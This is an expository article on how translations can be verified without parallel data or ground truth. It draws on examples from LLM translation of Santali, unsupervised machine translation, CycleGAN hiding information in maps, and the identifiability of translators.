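# Verifying Translations Without Parallel Data or Ground Truth

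## What it means to translate a system nobody can read

Translators can usually check their work against a bilingual colleague, a dictionary, or an older text that survives in both languages. Machine translation researchers use the term parallel data for texts paired with known translations, such as the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Ground truth is the correct translation, against which an attempt can be scored. Some communication systems have neither. Nobody can read the seals of the Indus civilization, and nobody is fluent in the clicks of sperm whales. People still propose translations of such systems, and computers can now generate them in any quantity. The problem is how to tell whether a translation recovered a meaning that was in the source.

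The problem also arises with languages that people do speak, where someone can check the answer afterwards. In *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) had three language models translate into English the opening paragraphs of a Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India. One output describes Sarna, an indigenous religion, including its sacred text and the number of its believers in the 2011 census. Another describes a railway line in the city of Patna, which the British built in 1862 and which ministers tried to revive in the 1960s and again in 2004. The third reflects on how children of the adivasi, India's indigenous peoples, learn courage from wild animals. The three outputs are about different subjects, so at most one can be a translation of the article.

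The railway text is the real one. GPT-5 produced it, and English Wikipedia has an article on the same line with mostly the same dates. GPT-4 invented the religious text and GPT-3.5 invented the one about wild animals. The Santals are themselves an adivasi people, so a reader guessing by subject matter had some reason to choose the religion or the animals. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same six paragraphs one at a time, it produced an appeal to prevent forest fires, an account of a Santal revolt and the fable of the thirsty crow that drops stones into a water pot.

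Even the railway translation has problems. In it, passenger trains start in 1974, but in the English article they run until 1974. The error may be in the Santali article, since Wikipedia's language editions are not translations of one another. But GPT-5 also translated the article a second time, paragraph by paragraph, and at least one of the two translations is almost certainly wrong about the railway minister of 1962–63. He renews the railway line in the first, but has two new roads laid because of "the Naga movement" in the second.

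### Fluent, faithful and projected

A translation can be fluent, meaning that it reads well, without being faithful, meaning that it says what the source says. This distinction is about as old as the evaluation of machine translation. An American review of 1966 called the two qualities "intelligibility" and "fidelity" (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025, *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*), and later evaluators called them "fluency" and "adequacy". *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) points out that a judge can assess fluency largely from the output alone, whereas adequacy is a relation between the output and the source. A fluent English sentence may drop a clause of the original, swap a name or reverse who did what to whom, and nothing in the English will show the error.

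Faithfulness also includes preserving ambiguity in the source. Gain and his co-authors give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. A translation that makes the proposal Ravi's, without support from the context, adds information, even if the proposal later turns out to be his.

A translation can be natural without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. Flamich and colleagues describe a system that ignores its input and prints a random passage of ordinary text in the target language. Its output is perfectly natural by their definition, but useless as a translation. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" specifies that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" preserves that detail but sounds odd, while the more natural "My teacher is nice" omits it. Flamich and colleagues prove that in nearly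 all practical cases, once a system is close to the best attainable combination of accuracy and naturalness, making its output more natural makes it less accurate. They expect the loss to be greater between distant languages, such as German and Japanese, than between close ones, such as Spanish and Catalan. If that carries over to whales, readers should be slightly more suspicious of a whale translation when its English is very smooth. People tend not to react that way. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites earlier work showing that fluency affects users' trust independently of adequacy.

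Projection is meaning that comes from the translator or their assumptions rather than from the source. GPT-4 projected an entire essay on Sarna. A plausible guess is that the model recognized the script, had seen it mostly beside writing on Santal religion and culture, and continued with those subjects. Choosing Ravi over Mohan projects meaning onto a single pronoun. Human decipherers are just as capable of projection, and it is harder to spot when the projected sentence happens to be true.

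Better models have not solved the problem. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. From English into some languages with little training data, such as Dinka, certain systems scored below 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Translations that score under 10 are almost useless. Where the system was a language model, the researchers took such scores as a sign of invented output, which they could detect because they had human translations for comparison.

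### Translators and the hypothetical bilingual

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) defines a translator as a function $f: X \to Y$, which takes any text $x$ from the source system and returns a text $f(x)$ in the target language. A translation is one output of that function. So somebody who offers a reading of a single inscription has not yet offered a translator. They also need a rule that covers the other inscriptions, including those they have not looked at. Most of the checks that people have devised test whether a proposed rule can do this.

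Ground truth is harder to define when no bilingual exists. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine one: a mermaid, fluent in both English and the communication of sperm whales. The correct translation of a whale's call is whatever she would say it means. Write $f_\star$ for her translator and $\mu$ for the frequencies with which texts occur in the source. The error rate of any other translator $f$ is then

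$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[f(x) \neq f_\star(x)\right],$$

the share of source texts on which $f$ and the mermaid disagree. This strict version counts a harmless rewording as an error, so they also allow a graded version, in which a difference between two translations costs anything from 0 to 1 according to how far apart their meanings are.

Sometimes English has no words for what the whale conveys. Sperm whales navigate by sonar, and a call might concern some feature of an echo that no human has ever needed to name. The mermaid would then say "(something about echolocation)". This is vague but faithful, whereas a specific sentence about the weather would be wrong. She might be able to translate more precisely, since people can understand words for a sense they lack. The same paper cites research in which people blind from birth understood verbs of seeing as accurately as sighted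 people did.

The mermaid gives "correct" a meaning, but nobody can consult her, so nobody can compute the error rate. The definition also assumes that she would have something to report. Paradise and colleagues imagine a conversation among cows that consists almost entirely of "I'm here. Where are you?", repeated. If a species' calls are like that, the complete and correct translation is short and dull, and any richer translation includes meaning that the translator added.

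### Four kinds of unread system

The easiest case is unpaired human text. Researchers try to learn a translator from a large body of French and a large body of English, neither of them a translation of the other. The evidence is plentiful and unusually helpful, because French and English writers discuss much the same world in much the same proportions. Researchers can also train the translator without bilinguals and then have bilinguals grade its output, which lets them measure how well a method works before trusting it elsewhere.

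Lost scripts offer far less, because the only text is what archaeologists have dug up and no speaker is left to ask. Decipherers do have physical context (a sign list on a storage tablet, an animal carved under a row of symbols) and sometimes a related script. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a newsletter piece, gives the standard example from Bronze Age Crete. Michael Ventris identified the language of Linear B as Greek in 1952. The older Linear A shares some 60 syllable signs with it, so scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of it without knowing what it meant. Many of the surviving texts are inventories, which contain little grammar. The Indus script has remained undeciphered for over a century. On December 4, 2026, National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026) reported on a new preprint that claims to have decoded its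 language, and on the dispute this has set off among researchers.

Researchers can keep collecting new recordings of animal signals. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, installed underwater microphones across a 20-by-20-kilometre area off Dominica that collect more than three terabytes a month. It also uses drones, swimming robots and tags on the whales to learn which whale called and what the animals were doing. Because the animals are alive, researchers can also play sounds to them and watch what they do. But human and animal worlds overlap much less than those of French and English speakers, and how much a given species' signals resemble a language is an open question. Euronews' *Could artificial intelligence help us talk with animals one day?* (2026) called translation "a distant prospect" in November.

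The newest case is the inside of a language model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which somehow encode what it has made of the text so far. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained to turn an activation into English and back again. In some ways, researchers have excellent evidence for checking the English. They can record as many activations as they like, they know exactly what text the model was reading, and they can alter the numbers and see what the model does next. This lets them catch some falsehoods outright. For example, an explanation might name a particular king when the text is about a historical dynasty but never mentions him, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a confabulation. But researchers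 often want to know what the model believes and does not say, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this, because the model's beliefs are unobservable.

### Bits, probabilities and vectors

A bit is the information needed to cut a list of equally likely candidates in half. Singling out one candidate from eight takes three bits, and singling out one from $N$ takes $\log_2 N$. Suppose a code has ten symbols, each standing for a different one of ten known English words. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to match them up, so finding the right one takes about 22 bits. With 100,000 words on each side, roughly the vocabulary of English, it takes about 1.5 million bits. Any of this information that the source text does not supply has to come from the translator's assumptions.

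A language model is a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece of a passage gives a probability for the whole passage. These probabilities reflect more than grammar. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times likelier than the same sentence with "father". The probabilities also depend on context. GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times likelier than "I just ate a giant squid", but when the words "A sperm whale said:" came first, it rated the squid sentence more than 5,000 times likelier than the cheeseburger one.

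This makes a language model a natural source for a prior, which assigns each possible translation a probability based on how plausible the English is, without reference to the source. A translator that maximizes only this probability, and is free to lose information, gives the same most likely text for every input. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, it could translate everything as "Hello".

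A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as the coordinates of a point, usually in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a longer text, arranged so that items with similar uses lie close together. The embeddings of each language form a cloud of points, and a common approach to unpaired text is to look for a simple movement, such as a rotation, that lays one cloud over the other. A language model also represents text with vectors, called activations. It passes text through a stack of layers, and at every layer it has one activation for each word or piece of a word. The word "bank" gets a different activation after "river" than after "savings", because the activation also carries information from the preceding text.

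### What counts as a check

A check on a translation counts only if a wrong translation could fail it. Checking whether the English makes sense does badly by this standard, as the Santali example suggests. Paradise and colleagues also tried this on a larger scale. They had GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini translate whole articles from ten languages with little training data, and had a model grade the English on its own merits. More than 94% of each model's translations scored at least 90 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-5. Many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations got zero when they were graded against the English versions of the same articles.

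Showing the source to the judge is not enough either if the judge makes little use of it. COMET is a widely used program that scores a translation from the source, the translation and a human reference. Gain and colleagues gave it good translations and then replaced the source with an unrelated sentence. For German into English, the average score fell only from 0.89 to 0.85. Replacing the human reference lowered it to 0.43. Nearly all of COMET's ability to fail a translation therefore comes from the reference, and a system nobody can read has no reference translations.

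A translation may be wrong even if everyone involved is satisfied with it. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility of two beings who converse through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural.

How likely a wrong translation is to fail a check depends on the kind of error. The shuffle test, which asks whether translated segments make more sense in their original order than scrambled, may catch a translator that invents each segment afresh but miss one that makes the same mistake throughout. We can measure the information a pass provides in bits. A pass provides more information when right translations pass more often and wrong ones fail more often. If right and wrong translations pass equally often, it provides zero bits, no matter how many pass.

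## Learning to translate from unpaired text

In 2017 researchers trained computers to translate between French and English from unpaired text alone. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, remarked that this "seems impossible". Goldwasser and colleagues give the usual intuition for why it sometimes works. The texts of a language form a complicated, lopsided distribution, and the simple transformation that maps it onto another language's distribution may be nearly unique. If so, that transformation is probably the correct translation.

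### Rotating one vocabulary onto another

The first step is to build a dictionary by rotating the English word embeddings onto those of another language, such as Italian. The two sets of embeddings have similar shapes but unrelated axes. Their shapes are similar because people writing in either language mention cats near dogs more often than near parliaments.

Suppose for a moment that a small dictionary already exists. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th English word in it and $y_i$ the embedding of its Italian translation. The best rotation is the matrix

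$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W} \sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I.$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$, called orthogonality, permits only rotations and mirror reflections. These preserve every distance within the English cloud, so $W$ cannot stretch the cloud to fit the Italian one better. The problem has an exact solution, $W^\star = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$ and the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the paired embeddings. To translate any other English word, one applies $W^\star$ to its embedding and finds the Italian word with the nearest embedding.

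A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 free parameters, which determine the translations of an entire vocabulary of 200,000 words. Specifying the matches word by word, without this restriction, would take more than 3 million bits. Assuming that the clouds have the same shape therefore greatly reduces how much has to be learned.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found the rotation without a dictionary. They trained a network, the discriminator, to distinguish rotated English embeddings from real Italian ones, while adjusting $W$ to make the discriminator less accurate. Once the discriminator does little better than chance, the two sets of embeddings roughly overlap. They then collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, used these pairs as a dictionary, and solved the equation above.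 They also corrected for "hubs", words that are the nearest neighbour of many others.

The test covered 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations. The top candidate was right for 81.7% of words translated from English into Spanish and 82.3% into French, slightly better than the same procedure with a dictionary of 5,000 words. It was right for 44.0% into Russian and 32.5% into Chinese, compared with 51.7% and 42.7% using the dictionary.

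Part of this success came from the choice of text. English-to-Italian accuracy was 66.2% with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and 45.1% with embeddings trained on general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the text. Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same subjects.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, considered this too favourable a test. On other text, they found that Conneau's program produced a usable English–Italian dictionary in only three runs out of ten, and never produced a usable English–Finnish one. Their own method first lists each word's similarity to every other word in its language and sorts these values by size. The sorted list contains only numbers, so one can compare lists across languages. The list for "two" is more similar to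 the list for Italian *due* ("two") than to the list for *cane* ("dog").

Pairing English and Italian words in this way gave a dictionary that was 0.52% correct. The program then alternated between finding the best rotation for its current dictionary and deriving a new dictionary from the rotated clouds, with random omissions to keep it from settling too early. It succeeded in all ten runs for every language pair tested, and reached about 33% accuracy for Finnish. A very inaccurate starting dictionary can therefore be good enough, provided that the clouds match.

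### From words to sentences

Word-by-word translation turns "une femme aux cheveux roses" into "a woman at hair roses". *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) starts from translations like this and improves them with two training tasks that need only unpaired text.

The first exercise is denoising. The program takes a real English sentence, drops each word with a probability of 10%, moves the remaining words by up to three places, and trains the network to restore the original. It does the same with French sentences. The exercise teaches the network what sentences in each language look like.

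The second is back-translation. Let $f$ translate French into English and $g$ translate English into French. The program translates a real French sentence $x$ with the current $f$, scrambles the result lightly (written $C$), and trains $g$ to recover $x$. The round-trip loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\Delta\big(g(C(f(x))),\, x\big)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ measures the mismatch between the reconstruction and the original. The program holds $f$ fixed during this step, then does the same with English sentences to train $f$. The input may be bad machine English, but the target is always a sentence that a French writer wrote. So $g$ learns to turn bad English into good French, and its output then serves as better training material for $f$. A discriminator also pushes the network to represent French and English sentences in the same region of space.

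After one round, the translation described the woman with pink hair as "a woman at glasses dressed in black talking to a man". The training text consisted of photo captions, so glasses were a plausible mistake. After three rounds, the translation correctly described her as "a woman with pink hair dressed in black".

On news text the system scored 15.05 BLEU from English into French, about as well as the same network trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reported 15.56 from French into English with a similar method. Scores then rose quickly. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported 28.1 for English–French. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) reported 22.5 from English into German, half a point above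 the winning system in a 2014 competition, which had used parallel data.

These collections of text were more closely related than they sound. For their first French–English system, Lample's group took about 30 million translated pairs and kept the English side of one half and the French side of the other. No English sentence had its translation in the French collection, but both collections came from the same sources in the same proportions. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that ordinary single-language collections may contain some human translations, which a system could exploit.

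### Choosing a model without references

Anyone training such a system has to decide when to stop and which settings to use. Normally developers score each version against human translations, but here they were supposed to have none. Lample and colleagues used the round trip instead. They translated sentences into the other language and back, and computed BLEU between the originals and the results, averaged over the two directions:

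$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{BLEU}(x,\, g(f(x)))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{BLEU}(y,\, f(g(y)))\big].$$

They then compared this score with translation quality measured against French–English reference translations. Within a training run, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.95, so the score was a very good guide to when to stop training. Across runs with different settings, the correlation averaged 0.75. Models chosen by the round-trip score were sometimes 1 or 2 BLEU points worse than models chosen with 500 translated sentences.

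This is good evidence that the score can rank French–English systems that all began with a mostly correct dictionary, but much weaker evidence about a system that began with a wrong one. Nobody can measure the correlation for sperm whales, so anyone using the score on their communication would have to assume that the correlation holds for them too.

### A perfect round trip through a wrong translation

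Round-trip translation detects lost information, so a translator that renders everything as "Hello" fails immediately. But a translation can be wrong and still retain the information needed to recover the original.

Take a French–English system that is perfect except that it swaps two animals. It translates *chat* (cat) as "dog" and *chien* (dog) as "cat", and makes the same mistake in reverse on the way back. "Le chat noir dort" becomes "The black dog is sleeping", which becomes "Le chat noir dort". The round-trip score is 100. In symbols, let $f$ and $g$ be the correct translators and let $\sigma$ swap "cat" and "dog" in an English text. The faulty pair is $f' = \sigma \circ f$ and $g' = g \circ \sigma$. Swapping twice changes nothing, so

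$$g'(f'(x)) = g(\sigma(\sigma(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = x.$$

Each English sentence is also fluent on its own. But over a large enough collection, an English reader would notice that the cats bark and chase postmen. The statistics of English can therefore expose the swap, but only if people use the two words differently.

In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) trained a German–English system that translated the headline "München 1856: Vier Karten, die Ihren Blick auf die Stadt verändern" ("Munich 1856: Four maps that will change your view of the city") as "Austrailia 1856: Eight things that can keep your way to the UK". The network had learned that *Vier* is a number, but "four" and "eight" occur in much the same contexts, and Kim and colleagues argue that back-translation cannot teach it to tell them apart.

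They explain why in an appendix. Training rewards the reconstruction but doesn't constrain the intermediate sentence, so in principle a system could learn any one-to-one code between sentences. They tested this on a toy problem with two "languages", one made of lower-case letters and one of capitals. Changing the case, which is the translation they wanted, and copying the letter unchanged both allow perfect reconstruction. All their trained networks reached zero reconstruction loss, so the loss could not show which solution a network had learned. The networks learned to change the case in all ten trials when the embeddings of "a" and "A" started out equal, but in only two of ten when they started out separate.

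Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. A map omits most of what a photograph shows, so a faithful round trip should lose detail, but the system lost almost none. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

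The information was in the map, as colour variation too faint for people to see. When the researchers added noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, the reconstructions changed almost as much as they could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed them. Chu and colleagues attribute the hidden information to the mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many photographs correspond to one map, so the model could satisfy the round-trip loss only by storing the extra detail in the map. A second part of the training required the map to look like a map, so that detail had to be invisible.

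Altering the intermediate output before translating it back is therefore a useful addition to a round-trip check. This also works for text, where one can reword the translation. It exposes codes that depend on exact wording or invisible detail, but it doesn't catch the cat-and-dog error, because the wrong word is visible in the translation and light noise doesn't remove it.

### Where the methods collapsed

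Søgaard and colleagues ran Conneau's word-alignment program on languages its developers had not tried. It translated 81.9% of words correctly from English into Spanish, but less than 0.1% from English into Estonian, Finnish or Greek. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words made no difference. The program did fairly well from Estonian into Finnish, at 29.6%, which suggests that the problem was how much these languages differ from English, rather than the languages themselves.

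Mismatched subject matter was just as damaging. Accuracy for English and Spanish was close to zero when, for example, one cloud came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. It was zero when the researchers built the two clouds with different embedding algorithms. Cutting the corpora to 1.1 million sentences per language reduced Spanish accuracy from 81% to 47%.

Some of these failures occurred because the program's search missed structure that the languages shared. Artetxe's method, published the same month, got a third of Finnish words right, and Søgaard and colleagues note that about one run in ten of the older program did reasonably well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Without a dictionary to check against, someone has to pick out the successful run by a score such as the round trip. In 2020, *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary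 Induction*, by Li, Luo and colleagues, still reported 0% accuracy for existing methods on many distant pairs, including English–Japanese, and proposed a better starting procedure as the remedy.

Whole-sentence translation fell apart under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues compared systems trained with and without parallel data:

| Into English from | BLEU with parallel data | BLEU without |
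|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| Russian | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 0.6 |

Subject matter also affected the scores. German into English scored 23.3 when both sides were news but 11.5 when the German side was political text, and the same change cut Russian from 11.9 to 2.3. The date of the news had an effect too. A system trained on 28.6 million Chinese sentences from 1995–2008 and English news from 2014–2017 scored 1.9 into Chinese, while one trained on only 1.7 million Chinese sentences from 2008–2018 scored 15.1. If a gap of a decade or so between newspapers can do this much harm, the gap between whale communication and newspaper text looks very hard to overcome for any method that relies on matching the two distributions.

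Increasing the unpaired text from one million to 100 million sentences per language improved translation between German and English by no more than about 2 BLEU points. A little parallel data helped far more. A system trained on 50,000 sentence pairs, together with back-translation, beat the best unpaired system.

The field has since moved on from learning to translate from unpaired text alone. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how single-language text, once used mainly for back-translation, is now used to train large language models that can translate without further instruction. Work on unsupervised machine translation continues, but now builds on such models. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and teaches it to translate between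 English and Polish with 100,000 Polish sentences and no pairs. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) uses unpaired translation to label nouns and verbs in languages that lack labelled text.

These gains are practical, but they are less informative about undeciphered systems than the 2017 experiments were, because the training data of a language model trained on much of the web probably includes many texts alongside their translations. No such texts are available for Linear A.

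### Matching the embeddings of different models

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of aligning clouds without pairs to neural networks themselves. Two text encoders, each of which turns a passage into a vector, will give the same passage quite different vectors. The paper introduces vec2vec, which translates one encoder's vectors into the other's. The system is given a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different passages. One motive was security, because someone who steals a database of vectors from an unknown encoder could use vec2vec to learn what the documents were about.

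The training combines familiar parts: a discriminator that compares translated vectors with real ones, a round-trip loss that penalizes vectors for not returning to where they started, and a similarity loss that penalizes changes in how similar the vectors are to one another. Jha and colleagues then took 65,536 unseen passages, in batches of 8,192, and measured how often a translated vector was closer to the correct one in the other space than to any other in its batch. Between encoders of different basic design, this happened 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% for untranslated vectors. Some pairs of similar design also scored 100%, but so did their untranslated vectors. On one of the harder pairs, removing either the round-trip loss or the similarity loss reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%.

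Performance dropped on less familiar data and encoders. On medical records, accuracy between encoders of different designs ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The amount of data also mattered, as accuracy was 1% with only 10,000 vectors from the source encoder but 81% with 50,000.

Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In the original hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. The strong form adds that one can learn, without paired examples, to translate between the representations of networks of the same kind.

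Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder case of matching images with words by comparing distances within each set. They used this method to build an image classifier without any labelled images. In their best result with a language model on ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the right category was among the top five guesses 56% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

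### The dispute over shared geometry

Researchers usually measure how much geometry vision and language models share by using a set of captioned images. For each one, they find the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then count the overlap. Huh's group did this with 1,024 captioned images, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated it with more in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 images and 0.8% among 15 million.

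The researchers explain that a small set contains few other cars to compare with a photograph of a car, so both models have the same ones as nearest neighbours. In a large set, the vision model's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make. When the researchers scaled the neighbourhood with the set, keeping it at 1% of the total, agreement held steady. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also object that successes at blind matching come from restricted settings, and ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories, is a fair example.

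Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence for convergence holds up. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that large networks look alike on some measures simply because they are large. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for a shared overall shape, but agreement about near neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". In November, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reported that more capable language models still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, though text and image models remain much further apart than two models of the same kind.

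Agreement about neighbours may not be enough for translation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the overlap measure does not constrain the distances between neighbours, and a rotation can line up two clouds exactly only if the distances match.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks trained to assign similar vectors to two observations of one scene, such as two captions or two photographs. They prove that, in an idealized world, a text network and an image network learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same scenes.

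Finding the rotation is a separate problem. They also prove that the averages and correlations of the two clouds are not enough to identify it, because every rotation fits them equally well once the clouds are standardized. Conneau and colleagues had tried to align languages with such statistics alone, and failed. Finer structure can identify the rotation. A text network trained this way reached 64% on the ImageNet-100 test without any image–text pairs.

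The theorem does not require images and text to resemble each other, which is encouraging for research on animal communication. But each network's own observations must be grouped by scene. For whales, researchers would have to watch the animals to establish which calls concerned the same event.

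## When two different translations fit the same data

Kim and colleagues' network, which translated *Vier* as "eight", might have done better with more or different text. But no amount of text would fix some translation errors, because two different translations fit everything anyone could collect.

Suppose an English speaker knows three facts about a swamp: alligators eat snakes, snakes eat frogs, and frogs eat (very young) alligators. An unknown language has three nouns, *dak*, *mur* and *pel*, and its speakers say *dak mur*, *mur pel* and *pel dak* equally often. The translator somehow knows that each sentence means "the first animal eats the second", and that the speakers are describing the same swamp. There are six possible dictionaries, and three of them make every sentence match a fact:

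| Dictionary | *dak* | *mur* | *pel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | alligator | snake | frog |
| B | snake | frog | alligator |
| C | frog | alligator | snake |

The other three dictionaries reverse the circle. If *dak* meant alligator and *mur* meant frog, for example, *dak mur* would mean that alligators eat frogs, which is not among the facts. Singling out one dictionary from six takes about 2.6 bits of information. The three sentences provide one bit, by halving the list, and repeating them a million times would provide no more. A translation is identifiable if the data leave only one candidate. Here they leave three, so the translation is not identifiable.

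We can add a fourth fact, that alligators eat alligators, and a fourth sentence, *dak dak*. Dictionary B translates the sentence as "snakes eat snakes" and C translates it as "frogs eat frogs". Neither is among the facts, so only A still fits. The new fact lets us choose between the dictionaries because it is true of only one of the three animals.

The four sentences would not be enough to settle the translation if the translator were also unsure about word order. If the eaten animal comes first, then *dak* = alligator, *mur* = frog and *pel* = snake also makes all four true. "Alligators eat alligators" reads the same in either word order, so it doesn't show which noun is the eater.

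Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*. The English facts are that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysids, which are small crustaceans. *Siarc* must be "shark", because it is the only noun that occurs twice in one sentence, so *eog* is "salmon" and *bennog* is "herring". Without *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, the other two sentences could also be about salmon eating herring and herring eating mysids. Goldwasser and colleagues note that circles of three can leave ambiguities even with unlimited text, but they expect few in a language whose speakers relate each thing to many others.

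### Symmetries of the source

In the three-sentence version of the swamp, replacing *dak* with *mur*, *mur* with *pel* and *pel* with *dak* produces the same three sentences. Any such symmetry in the source produces a different translator that fits the data equally well.

As before, $f_\star$ is the correct translator. Let $h$ be a reversible rearrangement of the source texts that leaves their frequencies unchanged, so that $h(x)$ has the same distribution as $x$. Mathematicians call $h$ a measure-preserving automorphism. The rival translator first rearranges the source and then translates correctly:

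$$f'(x) = f_\star(h(x)).$$

Because $h(x)$ and $x$ have the same distribution, so do $f'(x)$ and $f_\star(x)$. A test that only compares the distribution of the translations with that of English therefore can't distinguish the two translators. A round-trip test can't either, for the same reason that it failed to detect the swapped cat and dog. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) makes this argument for CycleGAN, the kind of system that hid photographs in street maps.

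In Shrestha and Fu's simplest example, the source conveys one number, such as a temperature, that follows a bell curve with mean $m$. The function $h(x) = 2m - x$ swaps each temperature with its mirror image around the mean. A translator that applies $h$ reports warm days as equally cold ones and cold days as equally warm ones. It produces exactly the right distribution of temperatures but gets nearly every day wrong. Lopsided distributions have symmetries too, since one can swap the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on. Shrestha and Fu prove that every continuous distribution has at least one such symmetry, provided that its density is positive throughout a region without holes.

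Text is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Swapping two sentences preserves the frequencies only if the sentences are equally common, and few pairs match exactly. But nobody has enough text to detect very small differences, so a near-symmetry can cause much the same problem as an exact one. The rival translator must also be one the method can consider. If the method allows only rotations of word embeddings, it excludes most rearrangements of the vocabulary, which helps explain why such a method could work for English and Spanish.

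Shrestha and Fu tested this problem by having systems rotate images of handwritten digits by 90 degrees, a task with an obvious right answer. Existing systems sometimes produced a different digit. Like a fluent but unfaithful text translation, the output of one system, U-GAT-IT, was more realistic but less accurate than that of the researchers' own method. Its realism score was 11.7, compared with 16.1 for their method (lower is better), but its average distance from the correct image was 0.25, compared with 0.11.

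### Constraints that restore uniqueness

Shrestha and Fu's method matches several subsets of the data separately. Suppose the temperatures come from summer and winter, and the season of each source text and each English text is known. The summer temperatures can be mirrored around the summer mean, and the winter temperatures around the winter mean, but no single mirroring works for both, so requiring the translator to match both seasons rules out the mirrored one.

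For any two separate regions of the data, at least one subset must assign them different probabilities. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) notes that two subsets can be enough, but more subsets make success more likely. If the chance that a given pair of subsets is too similar is at most $\rho$, the chance that a rival translator remains possible with $I$ subsets is at most $\rho^{I(I-1)/2}$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and five subsets, this is less than 0.1%, but the formula treats the ten pairs of subsets as independent, which is probably optimistic.

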